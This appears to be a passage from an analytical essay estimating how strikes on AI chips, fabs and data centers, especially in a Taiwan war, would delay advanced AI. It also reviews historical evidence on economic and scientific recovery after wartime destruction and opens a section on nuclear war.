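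A larger problem is that the $10.6 trillion measures a year's lost output, not destroyed assets, and much of that output would be lost at undamaged factories. The blockade would cost the world more than half as much as the war, yet it need not destroy any buildings. In that case, Bloomberg Economics expects it might take only months to restart exports from idle fabs.

Adding the fall in share prices would not fix this. The ten main customers of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and a war could wipe out a good part of that. But share prices depend largely on expected future profits, so adding the fall would mix present assets with future potential and count some of the lost output twice.

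The model also does not include an estimate of deaths. Taiwan has 23 million people, and its military targets are often close to its economic centers. The loss of lives, homes and fabs would come on top of the lost output, as would the loss of the island's democratic institutions if China won.

### Why Taiwan's share is sometimes 62% and sometimes 90%

Many articles say Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, for instance, attributes that share to TSMC alone. The 90% is a share of chips actually produced, while the 62% in the Bloomberg model is a share of production capacity as of 2024.

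That difference matters because some of TSMC's competitors have struggled to fill their most advanced factories, but it can't explain the whole gap. Suppose Taiwan has 62 of the world's 100 units of capacity and uses them all. If those 62 units are 90% of world production, everyone else makes only about 7 units with a capacity of 38, leaving more than four fifths of it idle, which is hard to believe. The two figures are probably also based on different definitions of "advanced". Taiwan's lead is greatest in the newest generation of chips, so a narrower definition gives it a larger share. The 90% figure is older too, and chipmakers have since added capacity elsewhere.

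For AI, the practical share is closer to 90%. Nvidia depends on TSMC, and EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's current chips for training. Engineers would have to redesign and test a chip designed for TSMC's process before another manufacturer could make it. Spare capacity at Samsung or Intel would therefore help AI developers much less in the first year of a war than one would expect from the 62% figure.

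### What a fab contains

A fab turns thin discs of silicon into chips by adding, patterning and etching layers of material, which takes many hundreds of steps and several months. The work happens in a clean room, where filters keep the air almost free of dust because a single speck can ruin a circuit. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs around $200 million or more, and ASML delivers only several dozen a year.

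The Council on Foreign Relations also names three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit layers a few atoms thick or find defects a few millionths of a millimeter across. It quotes the historian Chris Miller, who calls such machinery "irreplaceable". The Council uses this dependence as its main argument against a proposal that the United States destroy Taiwan's fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. If American companies stopped servicing the equipment, the fabs would stop working properly even if China captured them intact.

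Replacing a chip factory, or fab, would be harder to do quickly than to pay for. In March 2025 TSMC announced that it would spend $165 billion in Arizona on six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. That works out at less than $28 billion per fab, little more than half the price of a one-gigawatt data center. But TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there only at the end of 2024, four and a half years later. On that schedule, a fab takes more than four times as long to build as a large data center.

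One reason was a shortage of skilled workers. In 2023 TSMC said that too few people in Arizona knew how to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Builders can go faster where skilled workers and suppliers are already in place. TSMC's first fab in Japan, which makes older kinds of chips, went from the start of construction to its opening ceremony in under two years. In an emergency, governments might also waive permits and pay for round-the-clock work.

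Both projects, however, had help from an undamaged Taiwan. After a war, the technicians who flew to Arizona might be dead, in the military or unable to leave, and every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines from the same few suppliers at once. The shortage of new AI chips may therefore last longer than peacetime construction times.

Capacity outside Taiwan is growing, but too slowly to fill the gap soon. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that the world's carmakers need, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing Taiwan's supply in 2026 would put up to 1.9 million German vehicles at risk. It expects that number to fall by almost half to about a million in 2030, as advanced production expands in the United States and Europe. Carmakers are also comparatively easy to help, because battery-electric cars rely heavily on older chips that many factories can make, while the newest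 AI processors need the factories that are hardest to replace.

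## How many years would such attacks delay advanced AI?

If a country lost 90% of its AI chips but new ones kept arriving, it could be only about four months behind its old schedule a year later. If the attack also cut the supply of new chips by 90%, it would stay about two years behind until the fabs recovered. These figures are simple arithmetic, not forecasts, but they show why the share of chips destroyed is a poor predictor of the delay.

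### How fast new chips make up for lost ones

Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute and the amount triples every year. Without an attack, it would add 2 units over the next 12 months and finish with 3. If an attack destroys 90% of its compute at the start of the year, it has 0.1 units left, and if the 2 new units still arrive, it finishes with 2.1. It would otherwise have reached 2.1 units after about eight months, because 3^0.68 is about 2.1, so the attack sets it back about four months.

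The lag is much longer immediately after the attack. If a country's compute triples every year, an attack that cuts it from 1 unit to 0.1 returns it to its level of about 2.1 years earlier. The shortfall of 0.9 units remains, but it matters less as the total grows. After two years, the country has 8.1 units instead of 9 and is about five weeks behind.

Tripling is an illustrative rate, but it is close to the global one. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After a year, the country would be four months behind if compute tripled annually, ten months behind if it doubled, and about two months behind if it quadrupled. Attacks on chips therefore cause the shortest delay when the industry is growing fastest.

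The lag also depends on what happens to the fabs. The table assumes the same tripling, and that an attack on chip production cuts the supply of new chips to a tenth of what it would have been.

| What the attack destroys | Lag at once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 2.1 years | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| 90% of new supply | none | 10 months | 1.5 years |
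| Both | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Both, and 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

An attack on installed chips causes the most delay on the first day, while an attack on the fabs causes none at first but more each month. If both are attacked, the country's compute stays at a tenth of what it would have been, which keeps it 2.1 years behind for as long as the fabs are out of action.

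Developers also learn from the experiments they have already run, so the total computing done to date matters as well as the number of chips in place on a given day. If growth had always been threefold, this total would never fall more than four and a half months behind in the first row of the table. But it would recover more slowly than the number of chips, and would still be nearly three months behind after two years.

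### What an attack on chips leaves intact

Copies of the model weights kept elsewhere would survive an attack, and rivals may have copies too. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. A country that had lost its biggest clusters might also use stolen weights to stay competitive. It would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

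Better algorithms also survive, as long as someone who understands them does. Researchers measure their contribution in *effective compute*. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the calculations has the same effect as doubling the number of chips in the country. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from Epoch AI's researchers: the increase in scale that would have been needed to match a model's performance without the innovation.

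If better methods triple effective compute every year, on top of the tripling in chips, the total grows ninefold a year. A permanent tenfold loss of chips then delays advanced AI by about one year instead of 2.1. That is at the lower end of the range in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which uses the rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of about one to two years.

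For similar reasons, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that threats of sabotage could delay the most advanced systems for a while but would be unlikely to stop AI permanently. Some sources of progress do not depend on big clusters in particular places. The paper adds that developers would tighten security in response, and that better surveillance technology could make covert sabotage harder over time.

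### A simulation of strikes on compute

A simulation published in 2026 combines these effects to estimate how long strikes on compute would delay the United States or China. Its target is the effective compute needed to train a model that reaches a given milestone, such as superintelligence or an AI that does AI research better than the best humans. These two milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

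The simulation takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean and divides the total between countries based on Epoch AI's data on clusters. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. The simulation lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will have partly closed off China's imports, smuggling and rented access to chips abroad. A model from the AI Futures Project then estimates how quickly that much compute would produce better algorithms. The simulation removes the compute a strike would destroy, recalculates the path and measures how much later the country reaches the milestone.

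The author considers attacks that destroy 50% to 90% of the compute in a country's existing data centers, and finds that even the largest would hardly delay advanced AI. On current trends, more compute is added each year than the year before, so new chips soon more than make up for the loss, as in the worked example above.

An attack on chip production has a peak effect nearly ten times as large. The author thinks losing the most advanced fabs and the plants that package their chips would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if every supplier of machines and materials survived. But such an attack works well only when advanced AI is still some way off. Early on, most of the chips a developer will need have not been made yet, so an attack on the fabs can prevent their production. Near the end, the developer has already installed most of them, so losing the fabs would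 have little effect on the project.

Attacking data centers and chip production together adds little to the longest possible delay, but it makes later attacks more effective, because a country that has lost its installed chips must again depend on new ones.

The most extreme scenario causes the longest delays. It is a continuing campaign in which the attacker destroys 90% of a country's compute at the start and then 90% of whatever comes online each month, while most of the fabs are also gone. Extra compute brings diminishing returns to research, so losing a given number of chips slows research more when a country has fewer left.

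### Three years or five?

The author estimates that strikes would cause a "ballpark 1-5 year delay", but also reports that no scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The figures are compatible because an earlier attack on the fabs can cause a longer delay. The wider range also allows for error in a model with many uncertain inputs. Strikes on data centers alone may cause a delay of less than a year, below the low end of the range.

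At a discount rate of 5%, delaying the whole future by one to five years would remove 5% to 22% of its value. At 0.1%, the same delay would remove 0.1% to 0.5%. An attack that delayed only AI would remove at most these amounts.

To delay advanced AI by several years, a government would have to destroy dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, according to the author, who considers a Chinese attack on this scale almost infeasible. The smaller attacks that a government might risk would delay AI the least. The author doubts that even a successful attacker could use the time well.

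### What happens if the government takes over the chips

After an attack, a government could take compute from other users and give it to its leading AI developer. In the simulation, the developer receives 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of the compute built later, and uses all of it for AI research and development. It stops serving customers, which had taken up 37% of its most advanced compute.

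This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and fabs. A hypothetical example, which is not the author's, shows how. Suppose the leading developer had 20% of the country's compute before the attack and used 63% of that for research and training, or 12.6% of the national total. If the attack destroys 90% of the country's compute and the developer then gets 90% of what survives, it has 9% of the original total. Its research compute has fallen by less than a third.

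If the attack hits only the fabs, all the installed chips survive and the developer's research compute rises about sevenfold, from 12.6% of the national total to 90%. An attacker could bring superintelligence closer by mistake. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, might frighten Washington into giving its leading developer more compute than it would ever have had in peacetime.

That depends, though, on what the government would have done without the attack. If it was already about to pool the nation's compute out of fear of a rival, an attack would take away chips without causing any extra pooling. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects Beijing to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more even without an attack, so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the American ones. An attack on China after that would cause a longer delay than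 the simulation's figures with centralization suggest, and more of the country's chips would by then be in a few places.

Taking over the chips would also harm the banks, hospitals and software companies that rent them. A government might hesitate to cut these users off during a war.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The finding that late attacks cause so little delay depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms for the next AI and each generation arrives sooner than the last. A Redwood Research article gives a median estimate that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over all the research inside an AI company, if the company goes as fast as it can. The true figure could be far lower or higher.

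A millionfold improvement is six factors of ten, each of which would take two months at a steady pace. Losing 90% of its chips would then set a country back only two months. The pace probably wouldn't hold entirely, because AI researchers also run on chips and need more of them for experiments. The simulation accounts for this by making algorithmic progress depend partly on compute. Even so, a country in the middle of such an explosion could make up the loss far faster than one whose algorithms improve at an ordinary rate.

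If AI does not accelerate its own development, the same attack would cause a longer delay. Superintelligence would also be further away, so more of the chips it needs would still have to be made, and attacks on fabs would delay it more. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion has reason to expect a delay toward the upper end of the simulation's range, or above it.

The timing of an attack would also probably limit the delay. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state probably wouldn't start a war over a rival's AI program while superintelligence is only a theoretical possibility, and would be most likely to risk nuclear war once it was evident that the rival's leading AIs were going through an intelligence explosion. Under the simulation's assumptions, an attack on chips at that point would gain the attacker at most three years.

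### Who would pay to rebuild

The simulation assumes that the government under attack would spend whatever it took to keep to the original schedule, but acknowledges that private investors would probably be less willing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that even without an attack, a year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million. At Bernstein's price for a one-gigawatt site, a 100-megawatt data center would cost about $4.7 billion, so a year's delay would cost more than a tenth of the investment. An investor who expected further attacks would also have to allow for losing the building.

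Suppose frightened investors pulled back and the supply of new chips fell by half. In the tripling example, the country would then have 1.1 units of compute one year after losing 90% of its stock. It would be 11 months behind instead of four, so the investors' reaction would delay it more than the attack itself.

The one real test so far suggests they may not panic, since most of the large AI projects in the Gulf went ahead after Iran's strikes on AWS. But those strikes damaged only a handful of sites, and a campaign against every new data center in a country would be much harder to insure against. A government could step in and pay, as the simulation's author expects, reasoning that data centers must be valuable if a rival is willing to bomb them.

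### Damage to things other than chips

New chips can't be used without a working data center. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report's estimate that a single attack could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Many repair parts are on back order for several years, and China makes most or all of the world's supply of some of them. According to the report, Beijing would probably delay shipments to a damaged American site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

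This weakens the assumption that new compute keeps arriving on time. If transformers or cooling equipment are the bottleneck, a country may have new chips but nowhere to run them. AWS's slow recovery in the Gulf suggests the same. But the report's estimate is for one site, and a developer with several sites could move its most important work to another.

The simulation also assumes that researchers are unharmed. Its author notes that a state trying to keep a rival from building superintelligence indefinitely would have to target more than compute or rely on milder threats. A war that killed many of the people who design models and chips would destroy knowledge that no backup contains, and the simulation cannot estimate the resulting delay.

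### Would losing Taiwan cost a decade?

Jordan Schneider, a podcast host who covers China and technology, gave a much gloomier estimate in 2022. He wrote that replacing Taiwan's chip industry would take trillions of dollars and that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. One of his guests, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that a world cut off from Taiwan's engineers would be at least a decade behind. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* compares the 15-year figure with another report's estimate that other companies could catch up with TSMC in 20 months.

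Schneider and his guests were discussing chip output, while the simulation measures when a particular kind of AI arrives. A long chip shortage can cause a short delay in AI, as the tripling example shows. Suppose a Taiwan war leaves all installed chips running but holds new supply at 0.2 units a year, a tenth of what Taiwan would have added in the first year. Suppose also that better algorithms keep tripling effective compute each year, as before the war.

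If superintelligence was one year away before the attacks, the country needed nine times its present effective compute to reach it. After them, getting there would take about 1.7 years, a delay of roughly nine months, even with no recovery in chip production. If superintelligence was five years away, the delay would be about four years. Without any improvement in algorithms, even a milestone that needed only three times today's chips would take ten years to reach instead of one.

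These numbers may understate the delay because they assume that the country's researchers would improve algorithms as quickly as ever with far fewer chips for experiments. They also don't account for old chips breaking down during a 15-year shortage, when the country would struggle to replace them. However, moving chips to research would shorten the delay, and the numbers leave out this gain, which in the earlier example increased the leading developer's share sevenfold.

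The estimates also differ in what they treat as hard to replace. Breckenfeld thought that other countries could build new fabs in a few years, though he called that optimistic. The estimate of a decade comes mostly from the time needed to replace the engineers. A new fab may produce a large share of faulty chips until its staff learn to run it, and TSMC guards the methods that give it unusually good results. Breckenfeld expected retraining such a workforce to take a generation. Hassan Khan, the other guest, stressed how much TSMC's managers value having their best engineers in the room when something goes wrong. The simulation varies how much compute and chip production an attack removes, but not how many engineers survive.

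Khan also expected some workers in Taiwan to leave and take their skills to fabs elsewhere, although that would take time. TSMC has since begun volume production in Arizona, so some of its knowledge is now in use outside Taiwan. This suggests that 15 years is too long for AI processors in particular, since governments would probably send the best surviving engineers and machines to the fabs that make them. Carmakers and phone companies might wait much longer for chips. The 20-month estimate looks too short, because a competitor that matched the quality of TSMC's best chips would still need years to build enough fabs to match its output.

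### Delay for one country or for the world

A strike on the leading country would delay advanced AI only until someone else developed it, so it would change who got there first more than when. Wildeford put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, while *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a gap of one to two years. If an attack crippled American development, left China's untouched, and China kept up its pace, superintelligence would arrive at most six months to two years later. The delay may be longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and import American chips.

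A war over Taiwan would slow AI development in both the United States and China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues, with low confidence, that the United States might keep much of its advantage in compute because China also depends on Taiwanese chips. The simulation's author expects China to fare badly because its developers rely so much on imported Nvidia processors, whether bought legally or smuggled.

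A forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, tries to calculate how an AI race between two fictional companies would turn out. If China invades Taiwan in November 2026 and steals an American model, the American company keeps an eight-month lead, but a slowdown might let its Chinese rival overtake it. These results depend on growth rates the author chose, and the author admits that superhuman AI might need more compute than the calculation allows. The results illustrate how small the margins could be, but they are not much evidence about who would win.

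If each country struck the other's chips, the length of the world's delay would depend on how soon the first of them recovered. Threats alone might also delay both countries. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence would slow each side's own development as well as its rival's. That delay would last as long as both governments believed the threat.

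## Do economies and science recover from wartime destruction?

In economists' standard model of growth, a country that loses half its buildings and machines produces about 21% less at first and makes up half of that shortfall in 13 years. Real recoveries have depended on what else the country lost. Bombed Japanese cities returned to their former size relative to the country's other cities within about 20 years. German science departments that lost researchers to Nazi persecution still published less almost half a century later.

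### Why economists expect a recovery

The model goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who published it in 1956. In its usual form, output depends on capital, workers and technology:

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × (*A* × *L*)^(2/3)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (buildings and machines), *L* is the number of workers, and *A* is technology, meaning whatever makes each worker more productive. The exponent on *K* is capital's share of income, which economists usually put at about a third. Because the exponent is below one, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Losing half the capital therefore reduces output by only about 21%, since 0.5^(1/3) is about 0.79.

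Diminishing returns also help the country rebuild. Suppose it has 100 units of capital, 5% of its capital wears out each year, its population grows by 1% a year, and its technology improves by 2% a year. To stay on its growth path, it has to invest 8 units a year, 5 to replace what wears out and 3 to equip a growing and more productive workforce. After a war that halves its capital, 4 units a year would stop it falling further behind. But output has fallen by only a fifth, so if people keep investing the same share of their income, they invest 6.3 units, which leaves 2.3 to rebuild what the war destroyed.

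That surplus shrinks as the country catches up. Near the old path, the gap closes at a yearly rate of (1 − 1/3) × (1% + 2% + 5%), or about 5.3%, so it halves every 13 years. Output would be about 10% below its old path after 13 years and 5% below after 26.

The same figures can be expressed as years of delay. If total output grows by 3% a year, a 21% shortfall puts the country nearly eight years behind schedule. The delay shrinks to a little over three years after 13 years, and to about a year and a half after 26. In the break-even formula, however, the delay never shrinks, so the formula overstates the harm from a war that destroys only capital.

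### What has to survive

The calculation removes only capital. It assumes that the workers are still there and know what they knew before, and that banks, courts and markets still work well enough for people to save as much as they used to and invest sensibly.

If the war also kills half the workers, output falls by half and permanently stays at half of what it would have been without the war, because the surviving population grows no faster than before. Output per person would not change, so it is a poor measure of such a catastrophe.

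A loss of knowledge lasts too. Suppose the war lowers *A* by 10% because it kills the people who understood certain processes. Output falls by about 7% at once. Investment then falls with it, and output settles 10% below the old path. At 3% growth, the country stays three and a half years behind. A real country might relearn what it lost from foreigners or books, but the model doesn't include this.

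### Bombed cities

Japan's wartime cities are a good test of how places recover when they lose mainly buildings. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical target. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) followed 303 cities, and the bombing hardly touched about four fifths of them. Luck partly determined which cities suffered. The crew that bombed Nagasaki did so only because clouds hid its primary target, Kokura.

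The two economists asked whether the cities that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterward. Because cities can shrink for many reasons, the economists used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the shrinkage due to bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the loss was permanent, and −1 that the city fully recovered. By 1960 the coefficient was −1.05, or −0.76 after adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate. By 1965 the adjusted coefficient was −1.03. Government money explained little of the recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which suffered the heaviest destruction, the population grew by 55% to 96% from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

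Davis and Weinstein later studied 114 of these cities and found that a typical city regained even the specific industries it had before the war.

Most of the residents had survived. In cities with any casualties, bombing killed about 1% of the population on average, and most of the remaining population loss was refugees, who could return. The atomic bombs immediately killed a much larger share, 20.8% of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5% in Nagasaki, and the economists call these figures underestimates. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that the pattern of activity within Hiroshima was back to its prewar state within five years, even though the bomb had completely destroyed the center and spared the outskirts. The paper attributes this to the benefits people and businesses get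 from being close to one another, which drew them back to the center.

However, a city can regain its population by attracting people from elsewhere. Hiroshima's growth did not replace the dead, and Japan as a whole had still lost them.

The evidence from other countries, which the political scientist Daniel Smith reviews in *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, is more mixed. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found in 2004 that West German cities had recovered much as Japan's had, while East German cities had not. They suggest that central planning held back the rebuilding of housing in the East. There are few better historical tests of the assumption about institutions, since the same air forces had bombed both halves of one country. The test is imperfect, though, because many East Germans also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

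In Vietnam, Miguel and Roland (2011) found no lasting effect of American bombing on population density, poverty, consumption, infrastructure or literacy. Other researchers got the same result for southern Laos, but found that bombed villages in the north were still worse off four decades later. In Cambodia, the lasting harm came from unexploded bombs, which left some of the most fertile land too dangerous to farm.

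Some neighborhoods can remain worse off even after a city as a whole recovers. Smith and two colleagues used aerial photographs to measure how badly the 1945 firebombing had damaged each neighborhood of Tokyo. Decades later, the worst-hit neighborhoods had worse social and economic conditions and were less likely to have a registered neighborhood association. The differences were modest, but they persisted through one of the fastest economic expansions in history.

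None of these studies can show how a whole civilization would fare, because they compare places inside countries that survived. Davis and Weinstein measure each city's share of Japan's population. If the war had halved the population everywhere in Japan, those shares would have stayed the same and their method would have detected no damage. Bombed places could also get builders, food and new residents from unbombed ones, which would not be possible if a war struck every region at once.

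### Whole countries at war

Comparing countries avoids part of this problem. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 economies and on wars since 1870. The average war in this data causes casualties equal to 2% of the population of the country where it is fought, counting the wounded, missing and captured as well as the dead. About four years after such a war begins, that country's output is nearly 10% below its earlier trend. It is still about 5% below after eight years and recovers fully after about 12. Since the average war lasts three years, much of this recovery happens in peacetime.

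Destroyed capital explains only a small part of the fall in output. The capital stock declines by a little more than 4% over eight years, partly because people invest less, and in the growth model a loss of that size would cut output by only about 1.5%. Factories that survive still produce less when workers are at the front and supplies do not arrive. Federle and colleagues find that productivity drops sharply as soon as the war starts, and that the armed forces take in almost another 1% of the population over the first four years.

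This kind of disruption can end when the war does, which may be why these countries recover faster than the model's 13-year half-life implies. The study therefore supports the prediction that economies recover, but it is a weak test of how long a country would need to rebuild half its capital.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a failing economy can itself lead to war. Civil wars in the data tend to follow slowing growth and rising inflation. But the results barely changed when the economists kept only wars between states and dropped six that had short-term economic motives.

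The estimates are a poor guide to much larger wars. They assume that economic damage grows in proportion to casualties, so a war with ten times the average casualties would wipe out nearly all of a country's output, which is more than even the worst wars have done. The countries in the data also drew on the rest of the world to rebuild. For most of the eight years, their trade balances worsened, meaning that they imported more than before relative to what they exported. Wars also damaged some of the conditions that the growth model assumes. The independence of judges and the fairness of elections both declined in the countries where the fighting took place, and stayed lower.

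### Scientists and their buildings

A country can recover its output but still have lost its ability to produce new ideas. The economist Fabian Waldinger tested this on German and Austrian universities, which lost scientists and buildings at different times. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and those it considered politically unreliable, including about 15% of the physicists, 14% of the chemists and 19% of the mathematicians. A decade later Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings, and the fires burned most of the equipment and manuscripts that nobody had moved to safety.

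Both kinds of loss fell unevenly across departments. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians to the dismissals but none of its physicists. Bombing was so inaccurate that it hit some departments and spared others in the same city more or less at random. Waldinger could therefore compare departments with large and small losses of each kind, using their publications in leading journals at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. He measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments typically differ from one another.

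In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found that losing 10% of scientists, or about one person in an average department, lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of facilities temporarily lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations.

The short-run comparison is less certain than these figures suggest. Records of bomb damage are imprecise, which tends to make estimates of its effect too small. The working paper, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), corrects for this and estimates that a 10% loss of buildings reduced output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961. But by 1970 the bombed departments had caught up on every measure and were slightly ahead on some, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better facilities. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end.

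Most of the lasting harm went beyond the loss of the dismissed scientists' own papers. Waldinger estimates that by 1980 the affected departments had lost 9,576 papers in leading journals because of the dismissals, about a third of their output. The dismissed scientists themselves wrote only 1,181. The departments also hired less able people afterward, especially if they had lost someone outstanding, because leading scientists attract other good ones. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations.

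The loss to the world was smaller than the loss to Germany. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and most of the emigrants found posts at foreign universities. If the government had killed them all, other countries would have lost their work too.

Ukraine is a more recent but less conclusive case. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021. The war had damaged 22 of the country's top 100 universities. Of 535 leading scientists at those universities, 5.4% had begun to publish from a foreign institution. Surveys and official estimates of emigration are higher, at 10% to 19%, but cover different groups of researchers.

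Ganguli and Waldinger attribute the fall mainly to the loss of people and to less cooperation with scientists abroad, and think damaged buildings have so far mattered little. That fits the German results. But the data stop in early 2023, and papers often appear long after the work behind them, so the data are not enough to tell whether the loss will last. Scientists who neither leave nor die can also stop working because they have joined the army or have no electricity.

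### Equipment that nobody sells

Buildings and instruments are not always easy to replace, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, found that scientists who lost them did not soon return to publishing as much as before. They collected data on 102 fires, floods, break-ins and other disasters at research institutions, leaving out any that killed or injured scientists. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist at another institution who had lost nothing.

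After a disaster, the affected scientists published about 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18% fewer when weighted by the standing of the journal. Their output showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. Damage below $100,000 had no detectable effect, so the shock of the event does not seem to be the cause.

Whether the drop in output lasted depended on what the scientists had lost. Those who lost only generic equipment, which suppliers sell, soon recovered, but those who lost specialized equipment or material that they had made themselves published about a quarter less, weighted by journal, and their output stayed at that lower level. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed genetic strains that insurance money could not replace. One scientist had taken 14 years to develop them and said that replacing them might take as long.

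Laboratories did not lose specialized equipment at random, so other differences between the two groups might explain part of the gap. Scientists in older laboratories recovered better even from losing specialized equipment, often by moving to a new topic. Some of the equipment they lost was probably out of date.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler consider their findings compatible with the German results because they studied individuals, whereas Waldinger studied departments. After a scientist loses 14 years of work, the department can hire someone with a different project, but the scientist still bears the loss. Their model also predicts that replacing obsolete equipment can make scientists more productive, which may have happened in the bombed departments by 1970.

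### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

The most advanced AI depends on both scarce machines and scarce experts, so neither the bombed universities nor the purged ones are a close match. *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012) warns that research has come to rely far more on expensive equipment since the war, and that it is unclear how far its findings still apply. Bombing also did about as much harm to mathematics departments as to chemistry departments, although mathematicians need far less equipment. The 0.05 estimate for bombing may therefore reflect the loss of offices and libraries as much as the loss of instruments, which would make it a poor guide for researchers who need thousands of chips to run an experiment.

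The chips are generic in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's sense, which includes equipment that only a few suppliers sell. Any developer can use them, and the owner would have replaced them within several years anyway. As long as someone can deliver new chips, a developer whose data center burns down is in much the same position as a laboratory that lost only equipment it could reorder. In a Taiwan war, the supply of new chips would fail. The laboratories in the study suffered their disasters one at a time, and their suppliers were unharmed.

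A chip fab is harder to classify because suppliers provide its machines but not the know-how to run them well. The German evidence supports the view that engineers would be the slowest part of Taiwan's chip industry to replace.

Model weights and training code are also specialized, because developers make them for their own use. Unlike the strains in Santa Cruz, though, they can survive as copies abroad.

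An experienced research team has no such copy. If AI companies resemble German universities, losing a few leading researchers would harm them for decades, because the people those researchers would have attracted would go elsewhere. The harm might be shorter, though, because a company can offer a large salary to replace someone, while the German departments were hiring under a dictatorship and then in a ruined country. AI methods also change so fast that a newcomer has less experience to match. These are guesses, and nobody has measured how an AI company fares after suddenly losing its best staff.

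The damage would also depend on whether researchers fled or died. An attack that frightened them into moving abroad would set back their country's AI program and help another's, as the dismissals helped American and British science. A war that killed them would delay AI everywhere, unless others had already learned what they knew.

Losing people and machines together could be worse than the two losses added up. In 1950, German departments that had suffered both losses published less than the separate effects would predict, but the extra loss was small and later disappeared. The extra loss might be larger in AI, because researchers need chips to test most of their ideas, and chips are of little use for research without people who know what to try.

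That last point would change if AI systems took over the research. Expertise could then be backed up, and a war could no longer destroy it by killing people. But the economy would depend more heavily on machines, which weakens the standard reason to expect a recovery. If capital's share of income rose from one third to two thirds, losing half the capital would cut output by 37% instead of 21%, and the gap would take 26 years to halve instead of 13. Recovery would be faster to the extent that the capital is chips, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, because a country that replaces its equipment every six years is already investing heavily. If all capital were that short-lived, the gap would halve in about 11 years.

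At the extreme, machines do all the work and returns to capital no longer diminish. A country that loses half of its machines then never catches up with its old growth path, however well it rebuilds. It stays behind by the number of years its economy takes to double, which might be 20 years without AI but one year if AI has made output double annually.

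## What would a nuclear war destroy?

A general nuclear war could kill about 360 million people through explosions and fires and leave more than five billion without food two years later. The second figure is for a case in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun worldwide, countries stop trading food and farmers do not adapt. Scientists disagree sharply about the smoke. Germany and Japan rebuilt after 1945 with help from countries that the war had damaged less, but after a war on this scale few countries would have much to spare.

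### From the explosion to the harvest

A nuclear explosion first harms people through heat, blast and radiation. The heat burns people and starts fires kilometers away, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested. The blast wave damages buildings and can blow out some fires and start others. A weapon that explodes on or near the ground also lifts crushed debris into the mushroom cloud. Much of the debris falls nearby within a day as highly radioactive fallout, while finer particles spread around the world.

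Fallout does most of its damage near the explosions, but some of it travels far. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation of a small nuclear war on the Ukraine-Russia border. In the simulation, about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by soot landed in the southern hemisphere.

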